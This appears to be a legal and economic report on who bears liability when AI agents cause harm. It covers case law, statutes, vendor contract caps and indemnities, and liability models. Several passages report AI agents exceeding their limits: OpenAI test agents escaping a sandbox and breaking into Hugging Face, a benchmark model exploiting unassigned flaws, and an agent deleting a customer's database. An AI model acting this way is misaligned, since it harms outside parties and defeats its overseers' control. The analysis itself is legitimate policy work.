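The Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) is the leading decision on who accesses a computer when an AI agent does the work. Perplexity's browser has an assistant that shops on Amazon's website for the user. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI off the site, and a lower court ordered the company to stop. The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August.

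The judges rejected Amazon's argument that Perplexity was responsible because its servers directed the assistant. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or company, and the assistant was "a tool, not a person". Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so the judges concluded that the user accessed the site with the assistant's help. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity gain access.

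The decision helps labs and software companies whose agents run on a customer's computer, and shifts attention to the deployer. It helps OpenAI much less, because OpenAI's tests had no outside user and its agents contacted Hugging Face without going through a customer's browser. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that a court may decide differently when an agent communicates directly with someone else's servers. The Ninth Circuit limited the ruling to the facts before it and left tort claims open.

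If OpenAI did access the servers, Hugging Face must still show intent. One part of the CFAA covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that switching off safeguards while leaving a connection to the outside world could be reckless. Even then, Hugging Face would have to show that the access itself was intentional.

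The two cited precedents differ from OpenAI's case because the defendants meant their software to reach other people's systems. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread across a network and did more damage than he expected. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that harmed a car's system. OpenAI meant its agents to attack targets inside a test, and nothing public suggests that anyone there knew about the intrusion at Hugging Face while it was happening.

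California's computer-access law covers anyone who "knowingly" causes unauthorised access. Its phrase "causes to be accessed" fits an AI agent better than the federal wording does, but the law still requires knowledge. The basic offence under the UK Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to secure unauthorised access, and the Act itself gives victims no claim for damages. Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the law where someone negligently or recklessly releases a system that can do serious harm.

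Hosts and labs that are not deployers have further protection. The CFAA expressly bars civil claims for the negligent design of software, so Hugging Face could not use the statute to sue JFrog over the flaw in its package software. Trespass to chattels, a tort for interfering with someone's movable property, is also still available after the Perplexity ruling, but it too requires intentional interference.

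These statutes therefore do little to make labs contain their agents, because containment failures are rarely intentional. Federal enforcement could change that somewhat. An executive order of 2 June directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers, though prosecutors, too, would have to prove intent.

### Immunity for hosts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects American internet companies from claims that treat them as the publisher of information someone else provided. A repository might invoke it if a victim sued over a dangerous model that a user had uploaded. The defence fits poorly when a victim sues a cloud company for ignoring an attack from its servers, because that claim is about security and has little to do with publication.

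Labs have a weaker claim to the immunity than hosts, since a model's output does not obviously come from someone else. Plaintiffs in chatbot cases have tried to avoid the issue by challenging the product's design. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* describes the defence as becoming outdated, and cites a California jury that held Meta and YouTube liable for a young woman's social media addiction.

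Having no duty to outside victims probably protects most hosts better than any immunity does, but only while they are uninvolved. A host that does nothing about a credible report of an attack from its machines will find it harder to argue that it had no duty to act. This could encourage hosts to respond quickly to complaints, but it gives them little reason to look for attacks themselves.

### The defence that the AI acted alone

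From 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers labs and deployers. A host that only supplies servers may not have developed, modified or used the AI, but it would have little need for this defence.

The law creates no new claim. A victim must still prove negligence or a defect, and a defendant may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that others share the blame. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow but targeted. In a letter to California's governor, the University of San Diego (2025) supported the bill, saying it merely clarified what even its opponents agreed the law should be.

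Under AB 316, OpenAI could not defend itself before a Californian jury by saying that its agents acted on their own. It could still argue that no reasonable company would have expected them to find an unknown flaw and break into Hugging Face. How much AB 316 changes will depend on whether judges let defendants make much the same argument in terms of foreseeability.

Congress has done less, and no bill written specifically for damage by agents seems to have come close to passing. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems in general. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Congress's current debate over a "duty of care" for technology companies mostly concerns children's safety online, according to Axios' *Making companies liable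 could rein in runaway AI*.

### Calo and Lior on strict liability

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios he thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would have to show that the maker was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its AI, and the standards for reasonable care are still forming. Calo still thinks liability for negligence can push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

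Anat Lior of Drexel University thinks labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that hosts and deployers should bear a share when their choices contribute to the harm. She worries less about the difficulty of proof. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software.

The two positions overlap because Calo is predicting which standard courts will apply, while Lior is mostly saying who should pay and how a victim can prove the case. Inferring fault from a red light still falls under negligence, but it leaves much of the explaining to the defendant. A lab whose agent is found inside a stranger's servers would have to explain how that could happen without carelessness.

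The remaining disagreement is whether labs should pay even after taking reasonable care. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues that American courts can already require this under the doctrine of ultrahazardous activities, which makes people who use explosives pay for the damage they cause, however careful they were. Courts ask, among other things, whether reasonable care could remove the danger, whether the activity is common and whether its value to the community outweighs the risk.

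Calo's prediction seems right for AI in general, which is common and useful. The doctrine better fits running models without safeguards to see how well they can hack, which is much less common. Yet a lab can run such tests on machines with no route to the internet. If that would make the tests safe, a court has less reason to depart from ordinary negligence.

### Hugging Face's claims against OpenAI

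Negligence is Hugging Face's strongest claim, mainly because OpenAI had warnings from late May onwards. According to Axios, OpenAI's own technical report shows that the company missed or failed to act on several.

OpenAI also had a published warning in the May paper describing ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark it was using. The paper's sixteen authors included OpenAI staff. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, by seldo, points out that GPT-5.5 captured 210 targets in that study, but only 120 counted because it had reached the other 90 through a different flaw from the one assigned. Exploiting the wrong flaw inside a test is much less serious than attacking a stranger, but the result showed OpenAI that its models would ignore the intended route when another one worked.

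Courts sometimes judge carelessness by a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose continuing the tests carried a 5% chance of a $10 million intrusion. Any precaution that would have prevented it for less than $500,000 was then worth taking.

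OpenAI could argue that good containment is expensive. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new controls add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. Hugging Face would point to cheaper steps, such as pausing one evaluation after the June alert or cutting that evaluation's outside connection. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence, so the new controls should not count against OpenAI for that purpose, but they may be used to show that better containment was feasible if OpenAI denies that it was.

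OpenAI had a legitimate purpose for switching off safeguards, but Vorys' *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Agent Escape and Attempted Intrusion of Hugging Face* suggests that the decision may increase its exposure by showing that it was aware of the risk. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each such decision, the containment they relied on and who approved it. A serious record would help a careful lab, but it would be damaging evidence if the lab then ignored its own conditions.

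OpenAI's best defense is that its agents used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. Lawfare, a legal publication, noted that OpenAI's first account described neither negligence nor a misconfigured sandbox. US congressman Casar says in *OpenAI follow up letter* that the company's later answers revealed improper sandboxing and other significant security errors. His letter is a political accusation and would not prove his claims in court, but a lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce the logs it did not give him. OpenAI could also blame weaknesses in Hugging Face's security and ask a court to reduce the damages.

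On the public facts, Hugging Face would have a good chance of proving that OpenAI was careless. It should have a reasonable claim for the cost of rebuilding servers and hiring investigators, and a weak one for lost business. A successful CFAA claim would cover more of its costs, because the statute's definition of loss avoids the dispute over property damage. But that claim is weak because OpenAI lacked intent. Product liability and vicarious liability claims are weaker still. Claims against JFrog would depend on whether a software supplier owes a duty of care to parties it has never dealt with, and Modal has an even stronger defense.

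The Independent Tribune reports that Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to sue, but others might. Hugging Face's users could sue if the agents exposed their data, and they could name Hugging Face as a defendant too. The state attorneys general's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, which the states can enforce without waiting for a victim to sue. If Hugging Face had cyber insurance and its insurer paid the clean-up costs, that insurer could bring the negligence claim by subrogation, even if the chief executive did not want to sue.

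## How contracts move losses between labs, deployers and hosts

No contract limits what Hugging Face could claim from OpenAI, because the two companies had no agreement about the tests. By contrast, a deployer whose agent harms someone it has no contract with may owe the victim the whole loss, while its contracts with the lab and the host limit how much it can recover from them. They do this mainly through liability caps, which set the most one party can recover from another.

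These contracts do not bind an outside victim, who never agreed to them. Frankfurt Kurnit adds that they do not bind regulators either, and that courts may look closely at a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the agent. An ordinary OpenAI subscription would probably not have brought Hugging Face's claim under the cap, because a break-in during an internal test is unrelated to the subscription.

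### Caps and excluded losses

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, its contract for business customers, caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event. The version dated 1 January 2026 has the same cap, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

The cap does not apply to gross negligence (a serious departure from ordinary care), wilful misconduct, indemnities or unpaid bills. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the same list from the newer version. The list does not include breaches of OpenAI's security promises, which lift only a separate bar on claims for indirect losses such as lost profits. A deployer that lost $2 million in profits because OpenAI broke those promises could therefore claim for that loss, but only up to a year's fees.

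Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also cap liability at twelve months' fees. They rule out claims for lost profits and lost data, and they apply the cap to negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract. The only exception they list is for indemnities. A customer harmed by gross negligence would have to rely on the general law. Courts often refuse to enforce limits on liability for deliberate harm, but their decisions about carelessness are less predictable.

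Liability limits are lower still for trial versions of products. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* reduce the cap to $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less, and OpenAI accepts no liability. These limits matter for agents because labs often launch new agent features as previews.

Hosts use similar terms. The customer agreement of AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, bases its liability cap only on the fees for the service that gave rise to the liability. It also excludes liability for the value of the customer's content, so a company whose agent deleted a database on AWS could not claim the value of the records. Runtime, a smaller platform that runs agents, caps its liability at the greater of twelve months' fees and $100.

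Caps of this kind are normal in the industry. State of AI, an online compilation, reports that 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability, a figure it attributes to a March 2025 benchmark by TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre. The compilation warrants some caution because its figure for Anthropic's cap does not match the current terms.

A deployer may have more than one of these contracts for the same model. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* shows that customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service also accept Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic disclaims responsibility for the cloud platform. Other deployers may have no contract with the lab. PocketOS used Claude through Cursor, and if it never signed up with Anthropic directly, Anthropic's liability cap would not bind it. It would then need a tort claim against Anthropic, and courts disagree about whether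 deleted data counts as damaged property.

### Indemnities in each direction

OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS all promise to defend customers against claims that their services infringe someone's intellectual property, but none makes a similar promise for an agent that breaks into a third party's network.

Customers promise more in return. OpenAI's customers must cover claims related to their applications, their content or any use that breaches the agreement. AWS's customers must cover claims concerning their use of its services, including anything that happens under their account. The indemnity Runtime's customers give expressly includes "actions taken by your agents through systems you connect". Anthropic's customers promise less than these. They must cover claims about their inputs and about use that violates Anthropic's usage policy or certain other terms, except to the extent that the claim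 arises from Anthropic's wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of contract.

The liability caps at OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS nominally protect both sides, but they do not apply to indemnities. If a deployer's agent breaks into a system, the deployer could therefore owe the lab an unlimited amount, while the lab would owe the deployer at most a year's fees.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AWS | Runtime |
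|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the company's liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees for the service involved | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Losses it excludes | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Indirect losses, including lost profits and data | Lost profits, value of content, downtime | Indirect losses, lost profits, funds and data |
| Claims the company covers for the customer | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | None in its indemnity clause |
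| Claims the customer covers for the company | Its applications, content and breaches of the agreement | Its inputs and breaches of the usage policy or certain other terms | Its use of the services | Its data, its agents' actions and its breaches of terms or law |

### Terms on agents' actions

The clearest term on agents is in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November. It makes users responsible for what "dots and related agentic features" do on their behalf. Users must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including setting limits and reviewing actions.

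That standard is vague for a product whose main appeal is that nobody has to approve each step. After an incident, OpenAI could easily point to an action that a person could have reviewed but did not, and argue that the user broke the agreement and must cover any claim from a victim.

Deployers that build their own agents on a lab's model fall under more general terms. Anthropic leaves customers to decide where human review is appropriate and makes them responsible for all activity under their accounts. AWS also makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS's own breach caused it. A deployer may strengthen its insurance claim by arguing that the agent acted without authority, but that argument does not relieve it of responsibility under AWS's terms.

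AWS's service terms also treat the output of its AI services as the customer's content, for which the customer is responsible. If an agent on Bedrock writes a command that deletes a database, the deployer is responsible for that command. According to ConductAtlas (2026), AWS's terms for agent payments require developers who let agents spend money to accept full liability for the transactions. Cloudways, which hosts agents built on OpenClaw, the platform in the gym booking case, makes customers pay the model bills from "runaway workflows".

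Labs and hosts keep the power to stop an agent. AWS can suspend a customer whose use poses a security risk to anyone, including third parties. OpenAI can suspend a service to prevent a security emergency, and Anthropic can do so when a customer violates its usage policy. For some models, Anthropic may also keep and review customers' data for safety, even if it had promised not to retain it. The terms permit these actions but do not require the companies to take them for a victim's benefit. A lab that spots a customer's agent attacking a third party therefore has little contractual reason to step in, although ignoring the attack could hurt the lab in a negligence case.

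### Shared responsibility and an agent's permissions

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers under the shared responsibility model. The provider secures its buildings, its hardware and the software that keeps customers' systems separate, while the customer secures what it runs there, including data, accounts and access settings. AWS's agreement likewise commits AWS to "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their content, and requires customers to configure the services properly, protect their accounts and back up their data.

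The deployer, as the host's customer, decides which passwords an agent gets, what it can delete and which networks it can reach, and is responsible for those permissions. This holds even when the host helps build the system. If AWS consultants design an AI tool for a customer, the customer alone is responsible for access and permissions in the live environment, and must keep AWS's staff out of it.

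Responsibility for the deletion at PocketOS is harder to divide. PocketOS made a mistake by leaving the access key within the agent's reach, but Railway, the host, had designed both the key and the deletion process. A customer can only choose from the permissions a host offers and can only restrict what it understands. Only Railway could add a delay to deletions, which it later did.

Cloud providers devised the shared responsibility model for two parties, and an AI agent adds a third, the lab. Neither the host nor the deployer controls how readily an AI model breaks its instructions to finish a task. The lab has the most influence over that, but its terms leave most of the resulting loss with the deployer.

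### A $10 million loss

Suppose a deployer's agent breaks into an outside company and the deployer owes the victim $10 million. The deployer has $5 million of insurance above a $250,000 retention. In the previous twelve months, it paid the lab $300,000 and the host $50,000. Each contract caps liability at the amount paid under it in that period.

The deployer pays the first $250,000. The insurer pays the next $5 million, which uses up the policy, and the deployer pays the remaining $4.75 million, so each pays $5 million in total. Together they can recover at most $350,000 from the lab and the host, or 3.5% of the loss. The policy or state law determines whether the insurer or the deployer gets that money first.

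| | Before recovery | If the deployer recovers first | If the insurer recovers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | $5,000,000 | $4,650,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Insurer | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $4,650,000 |
| Lab | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Host | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

In practice, the deployer could easily recover nothing. It would have to show that the lab and the host broke their contracts or were careless. Both could also argue that money the deployer owes to a third party is an indirect loss, which their terms exclude altogether.

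The victim could avoid the caps by suing the lab in tort. If it won $5 million from the lab and $5 million from the deployer, the lab could try to recover its share under the deployer's indemnity. If the indemnity were worded as broadly as OpenAI's, the lab could seriously argue that the claim was related to the deployer's application. It might still fail, because courts often read an indemnity narrowly when a company wants to be repaid for its own negligence. If it succeeded, the deployer would again be responsible for the full $10 million. The deployer's insurer might not cover the lab's half, because liability policies often exclude liability that a policyholder took on only by contract.

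If a deployer agrees to indemnify a lab but cannot pay, the lab keeps the loss. An indemnity from a start-up with $200,000 in the bank is worth at most $200,000, unless insurance covers it. Labs that sell to small deployers therefore still have some reason to prevent large losses to outsiders, whatever the terms of their contracts.

### Limits on subrogation

Through subrogation, the deployer's insurer takes over the deployer's claims against the lab and the host, subject to the same caps. After paying $5 million, it can pursue at most $350,000, which it may have to share with its policyholder. Legal fees could use up much of that. An insurer that expects to recover almost nothing from labs has little reason to investigate what a lab did wrong, so subrogation puts hardly any pressure on labs in these cases.

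Arbitration clauses also make it harder for insurers to recover losses from labs. OpenAI and Anthropic both require customers to arbitrate disputes privately, and Anthropic's customers also give up the right to join a class action. An insurer that takes over a customer's claim is usually bound by such a clause. Travelers could sue Blackbaud in open court over many clients' small losses at once. Under terms like Anthropic's, an insurer would probably have to arbitrate each client's claim separately, and few claims of that size would be worth the cost.

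A victim's own insurer does not face this limit, because no contract with OpenAI would cap a claim that an insurer took over from Hugging Face. The cap therefore protects a lab from its customers' insurers but not from the insurers of victims who have no contract with it. This matters most when the lab is also the deployer, because a lab that lets an agent escape from its own test has no customer to share the loss with. That gives the lab a stronger financial reason to contain its test agents than the agents its customers run.

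### Control and bargaining power

Labs and hosts can reasonably defend these terms. The deployer chooses the task, hands over the passwords and decides when a person must approve an action, and the lab usually sees none of this in advance. The deployer also knows what an accident in its business could cost, and can buy insurance or avoid risky uses.

A lab that paid for every loss would also have to raise its prices. In the example, the loss equals about 33 years of the lab's fees from that customer. If one such customer in a hundred caused a $10 million loss each year, the lab would need another $100,000 a year from each of them, a third more than they pay now. Unless the lab could identify careless customers and charge them more, careful customers would help pay for the losses they caused.

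The defence works well for an agent's permissions but less well for the model itself, which the deployer cannot inspect. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid reverse engineering. OpenAI gives business customers an independent audit report on its security policies and controls on request, but the agreement does not mention tests of how the model behaves. OpenAI guarantees that its services will match their documentation, which is more than Anthropic offers. Neither guarantee would help much if an agent did its job in a way nobody foresaw.

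Deployers cannot easily put a price on that risk either. A car-rental software company is unlikely to manage what insurers still struggle to do.

Most customers cannot bargain over the terms. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, and AWS can change its agreement by posting a new version, which customers accept by continuing to use the services. AWS's *What's Changed* (2026) lists five updates between September 2025 and June 2026. Most dealt with addresses and local subsidiaries, and the one that touched the liability clauses added references to the limits imposed by law, so these updates do not show AWS using this power to shift losses. The larger problem is that customers gain little by switching suppliers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS all cap their liability at a year's fees.

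The objection therefore seems strongest where the model's own behaviour causes the loss and the deployer had set sensible limits. The standard terms rarely separate that case from one in which the deployer left an administrator's password exposed. OpenAI's exception for gross negligence partly does so, but the deployer would need evidence from inside the lab to use it. Morgan Lewis advises companies to keep logs of an agent's instructions, permissions, decisions and human approvals. Those records could at least show that the deployer had taken sensible precautions.

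### Negotiated terms

Large customers can sometimes get better terms. OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers, approved in April 2026, drops the customer's indemnity and mandatory arbitration. Federal agencies generally cannot promise open-ended indemnities, so dropping the indemnity may reflect the law more than the government's bargaining power. The agreement also narrows OpenAI's right to suspend the service, but it keeps the twelve-month cap, with added exceptions for fraud and for injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence. If even the US government accepted the cap, smaller customers probably have little chance of removing it.

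A more realistic request is a super-cap, a higher limit for particular losses such as data breaches. Companies often set it as a multiple of annual fees. In the $10 million example, a super-cap of five times the fees would raise the lab's maximum liability from $300,000 to $1.5 million. The deployer and its insurer could then recover up to 15.5% of the loss. No super-cap written for damage caused by agents appears to be public.

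Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that deployers ask vendors to indemnify them for "unauthorized autonomous conduct", and expects vendors to demand human oversight in return. This exchange would tie liability more closely to control over the agent than the standard terms do. The vendor would pay if the agent broke limits that the deployer had properly set, and the deployer would pay if it had not set any limits.

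Contracts can also require a party to carry insurance. Anthropic's commercial terms do not require either side to do so, though Frankfurt Kurnit expects insurance to be a regular subject of vendor agreements. The requirement is most useful when the other party is a small company that would otherwise struggle to pay what it owes. The contract also needs a higher liability cap. If a host carries $5 million of liability insurance but its contract limits its liability to $50,000, its insurer will pay the deployer no more than $50,000.

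## Proposals for dividing liability and the incentives they create

Standard contracts leave most of a loss with the deployer, even when the lab or the host could have prevented it more cheaply. Many proposals would shift the loss towards whoever could have prevented it. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that when any one of several parties could prevent an accident alone, the law should hold liable the one that could do so at the lowest cost. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) call that party the "cheapest cost avoider", also known as the least-cost avoider. They explain that the parties could agree on precautions among themselves if bargaining cost nothing. OpenAI could hardly have negotiated in advance with every company its agents might break into, so the law has to assign liability instead.

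At PocketOS, a narrower access key or a delay on deletions would probably have saved the database. Railway's new delay protects all its customers at once, so Railway was arguably the least-cost avoider. Other incidents are harder to assign. As Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents*, the least-cost-avoider approach assumes that one party's care is enough to prevent the accident. When the best protection requires two parties to act, making only one of them pay gives the other no reason to help.

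### The controls each party holds

- **The lab** trains the model, tests how readily it breaks instructions, and adds filters against dangerous uses. If it runs the model as an online service, it can also watch for misuse and cut off access.
- **The deployer** chooses the agent's task, passwords and permissions, decides which actions need a person's approval, and keeps backups.
- **The host** isolates the agent from other systems, restricts its network connections and monitors traffic. It can also build delays or confirmations into destructive commands.

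OpenAI was in charge of nearly all of these controls in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, so making it pay would have given it a reason to take almost every useful precaution. Dividing the loss is harder when the lab, deployer and host are separate companies.

### Care and activity

Liability affects both how carefully a company runs its agents and how much it uses them. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) separated these effects, which economists call care and activity. A driver takes care by driving slowly and reduces activity by driving less. For a lab, isolating a hacking test is care, and the number of such tests is activity.

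In negligence cases, courts look mostly at how careful the defendant was. A careful driver who hits someone owes nothing, so the risk to others gives that driver no financial reason to drive less. Under strict liability, the driver would owe damages even when careful, so each extra trip would raise the driver's expected costs.

Strict liability also encourages precautions that a court cannot observe. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the mirror. A lab's equivalent might be how hard its staff look for dangerous behaviour before releasing a model.

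### A $20 million incident

Suppose an agent could cause a $20 million loss to an outside victim. Precautions would cost the lab $250,000 a year and the deployer $120,000. The probability of the incident depends on which of them takes precautions.

| Who takes care | Yearly probability | Expected loss | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Lab only | 2% | $400,000 | $250,000 | $650,000 |
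| Deployer only | 3% | $600,000 | $120,000 | $720,000 |
| Both | 1% | $200,000 | $370,000 | $570,000 |

The total is lowest when both the lab and the deployer take care. But suppose the law makes each pay half of any loss, however careful it was. If the deployer is already taking care, the lab's care would cost $250,000 and cut the expected loss by $400,000. The lab would save only half of that $400,000, or $200,000, so it would not take care. If the lab is already taking care, the deployer would have to spend $120,000 to save $100,000, so it would not take care either.

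Schäfer and Schönenberger show that any fixed division has this weakness. A party that pays a fraction *f* of the loss increases its care only until

marginal cost of care = *f* × marginal reduction in expected loss.

If two parties split liability equally, each bears only half the loss, so each stops spending on care when another dollar would prevent two dollars of loss. Ideally, each would keep spending until another dollar prevented only one dollar of loss.

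A negligence rule solves this problem if a careless party must pay the whole loss when the other was careful. A careless lab would then expect to pay $600,000 a year, which it could avoid by spending $250,000 on care. A careless deployer would expect to pay $400,000, which it could avoid by spending $120,000. Both would therefore take care. If both were careless and shared the loss, each would expect to pay $500,000, and either could avoid that by taking care.

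The victim still bears the remaining risk, an expected loss of $200,000 a year, because nobody was negligent. The companies also have an incentive to run agents whose total costs exceed their earnings. Suppose the agent earns $450,000 a year before the cost of care. The lab and deployer would run it because together they would make $80,000 after paying for care. Once the victim's expected loss is included, the agent costs $120,000 more than it earns. Strict liability would make the companies count the victim's loss too.

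The next table compares several rules, assuming that the lab and the deployer cannot bargain with each other.

| Rule | Who takes care | Total yearly cost | Who bears the remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Neither | $1,000,000 | Victim |
| Strict liability for the lab alone | Lab | $650,000 | Lab |
| Strict liability for the deployer alone | Deployer | $720,000 | Deployer |
| Equal split | One of them | $650,000 or $720,000 | Lab and deployer |
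| Negligence | Both | $570,000 | Victim |
| Strict liability for both, with a careless party paying a careful one's share | Both | $570,000 | Lab and deployer |

In this example, a host can also halve the remaining 1% risk by monitoring its network for $150,000 a year. For one deployer, this prevents $100,000 of expected loss, so it is not worth buying. If the same system can cover ten similar deployers, it prevents $1 million and is easily worth the price.

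### Strict liability for labs

In *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) recommend strict liability for a subset of AI harms. They expect many firms to build their first commercial agents on general-purpose models from a few developers. If that is right, strict liability for labs would need to cover only a few companies, and one improvement to a model could protect people from harm by many deployers' agents. Strict liability would also spare courts from deciding how much testing is enough in a field that changes every few months.

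If labs paid for every loss, they could use discounts to give deployers a reason to restrict their agents. In the example, a careful lab would save $200,000 a year if the deployer also took care, which costs the deployer $120,000. The lab could therefore offer a $150,000 discount to deployers that limited their agents' permissions. Herbosch doubts that such bargains are reliable, because experiments do not support the theory behind them and AI's unpredictability makes its risks hard to price. A lab also cannot inspect every customer, but it could build some limits into its products, such as blocking deletions until a person confirms them.

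Victims can also take precautions, and full compensation weakens their reason to do so. Shavell proposes that the defendant owe nothing if the victim was careless; a milder rule would only reduce the damages. The weaker incentive is probably a small problem for companies like Hugging Face, which need good security against criminals whether or not labs pay for their agents' break-ins.

Courts may be reluctant to impose strict liability, partly because they usually reserve it for dangerous activities that are also uncommon. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that common activities should not be exempt. Agents that can break into strangers' systems do not become safer when many companies use them, and wider use means more incidents.

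Weil and colleagues would also expand punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation for the victim's loss, to make labs guard against catastrophes too large to insure. Suppose that for every hundred $20 million incidents there is one that costs $10 billion, of which the lab can pay only $2 billion. The lab has no financial reason to prevent the other $8 billion of harm. Adding $80 million to the award in each smaller incident would give it a reason, provided that the same precautions prevent both kinds of incident. However, courts would have to estimate the risk of catastrophe. They also normally award punitive damages only for serious misconduct, so a legislature would probably have to authorise such awards against labs that had been unlucky or only slightly careless.

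### Primary liability for deployers

Deployers decide how many agents to run and what to let them do, so making deployers liable directly affects both how much they use agents and how carefully. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) adds that deployers can no longer call this kind of harm unforeseeable, given the incidents already published.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar result from Promise Theory, a way of analysing cooperation between independent actors. His "Downstream Principle" holds that whoever accepts something is responsible for accepting it. A language model only recommends an action, and the software around it can reject the recommendation. Burgess therefore gives the agent's owner "the ultimate responsibility", although he accepts that negligence elsewhere can shift the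 blame.

The principle is a weak guide to who should pay. Burgess also holds the tools an agent uses responsible for allowing it access. By that reasoning, Hugging Face might share the blame for accepting credentials that OpenAI's agents had stolen. The ability to refuse a request helps only those who have reason to suspect it, and a deployer often cannot tell how a model will behave.

Deployer liability also does worse than lab liability in the example, because the deployer's care removes less of the risk. Blycha and colleagues further object that strict liability could discourage deployers from using agents at all if they cannot manage or insure the exposure. They propose registering each agent to an identified legal person, checking its actions against legal rules as it runs, and allowing its authority to be revoked. These measures would help a victim find the right defendant, but not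 help a deployer judge the model it had bought.

### Duties on hosts

A host can spread the cost of monitoring over many customers. In the example, monitoring is worth its price once the host has two similar deployers. But a host that bore a third of each loss would save only about $33,000 per deployer, so it would not buy the system until it had five. A duty of care based on the host's size would avoid that gap between two and five deployers by requiring large cloud companies to monitor for attacks while exempting a small host with one customer.

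Besides costing money, monitoring can expose customers' private data, and an authorised security test may look exactly like an attack. If a host must pay for every attack it misses but owes nothing for wrongly cutting off a customer, it will cut off too many customers.

Lawmakers could start with narrower duties, such as requiring hosts to act quickly on credible reports of an attack from their machines, keep records that help trace the attacker, and delay irreversible commands by default. Railway's example suggests that such delays are practical. A duty to act on reports would have mattered less at Modal, which apparently did not know about the attack.

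### Joint liability with contribution

Under joint liability, a victim can collect the whole loss from any one of the responsible companies. The company that pays can then recover the others' shares, a right called contribution. Hugging Face could therefore collect without first working out how much of its loss came from the model, the permissions or the sandbox.

The effect on incentives depends on how the companies divide the loss afterwards. Splitting it equally regardless of fault would bring back the problem in the example. The division should depend on fault, with an equal split only when everyone was careful. The lab and the deployer would then each expect to pay $100,000 a year while both took care. The lab's expected bill would rise to $600,000 if it stopped taking care, and the deployer's would rise to $400,000 if it did the same. Both therefore take care, the victim gets paid,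 and the companies have to count the remaining risk when they decide how many agents to run.

This is the best result of any rule in the table, but it depends on whether a court can tell who was careless. It may also take two lawsuits, one by the victim and another between the defendants. A statute creating joint liability would need to bar broad indemnities, which could pass the lab's share back to the deployer.

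Labs would also object that victims would sue them first because they have the most money. A careful lab could pay $20 million for a bankrupt deployer's mistake and recover nothing. That would be unfair, but the risk would give labs a reason to be selective about who gets their most capable agents. Leaving the loss with the victim would give nobody a reason to take more care.

### Herbosch's framework

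Herbosch would let outside victims sue both the lab and the deployer but would hold each to a different standard. The lab would be strictly liable to any victim who was not negligent, with two exceptions. It would not pay when the harm resulted from a deployer's informed and voluntary decision, or when the agent brought large benefits to people other than the lab and its customers.

Deployers would be liable only for negligence, but the more they knew about an agent's limits, the more care they would owe. A well-informed deployer using a simple tool would face something close to strict liability, while a small business using a complex agent that its supplier had barely explained would owe less care. Labs would therefore have a reason to describe their products' weaknesses honestly.

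This combination works in the $20 million example. The deployer would spend the $120,000 on precautions because it would then owe nothing, whereas if it were careless it would expect to pay $200,000 a year even if it bore only half the loss. The lab would also take care, because it would pay for the remaining risk.

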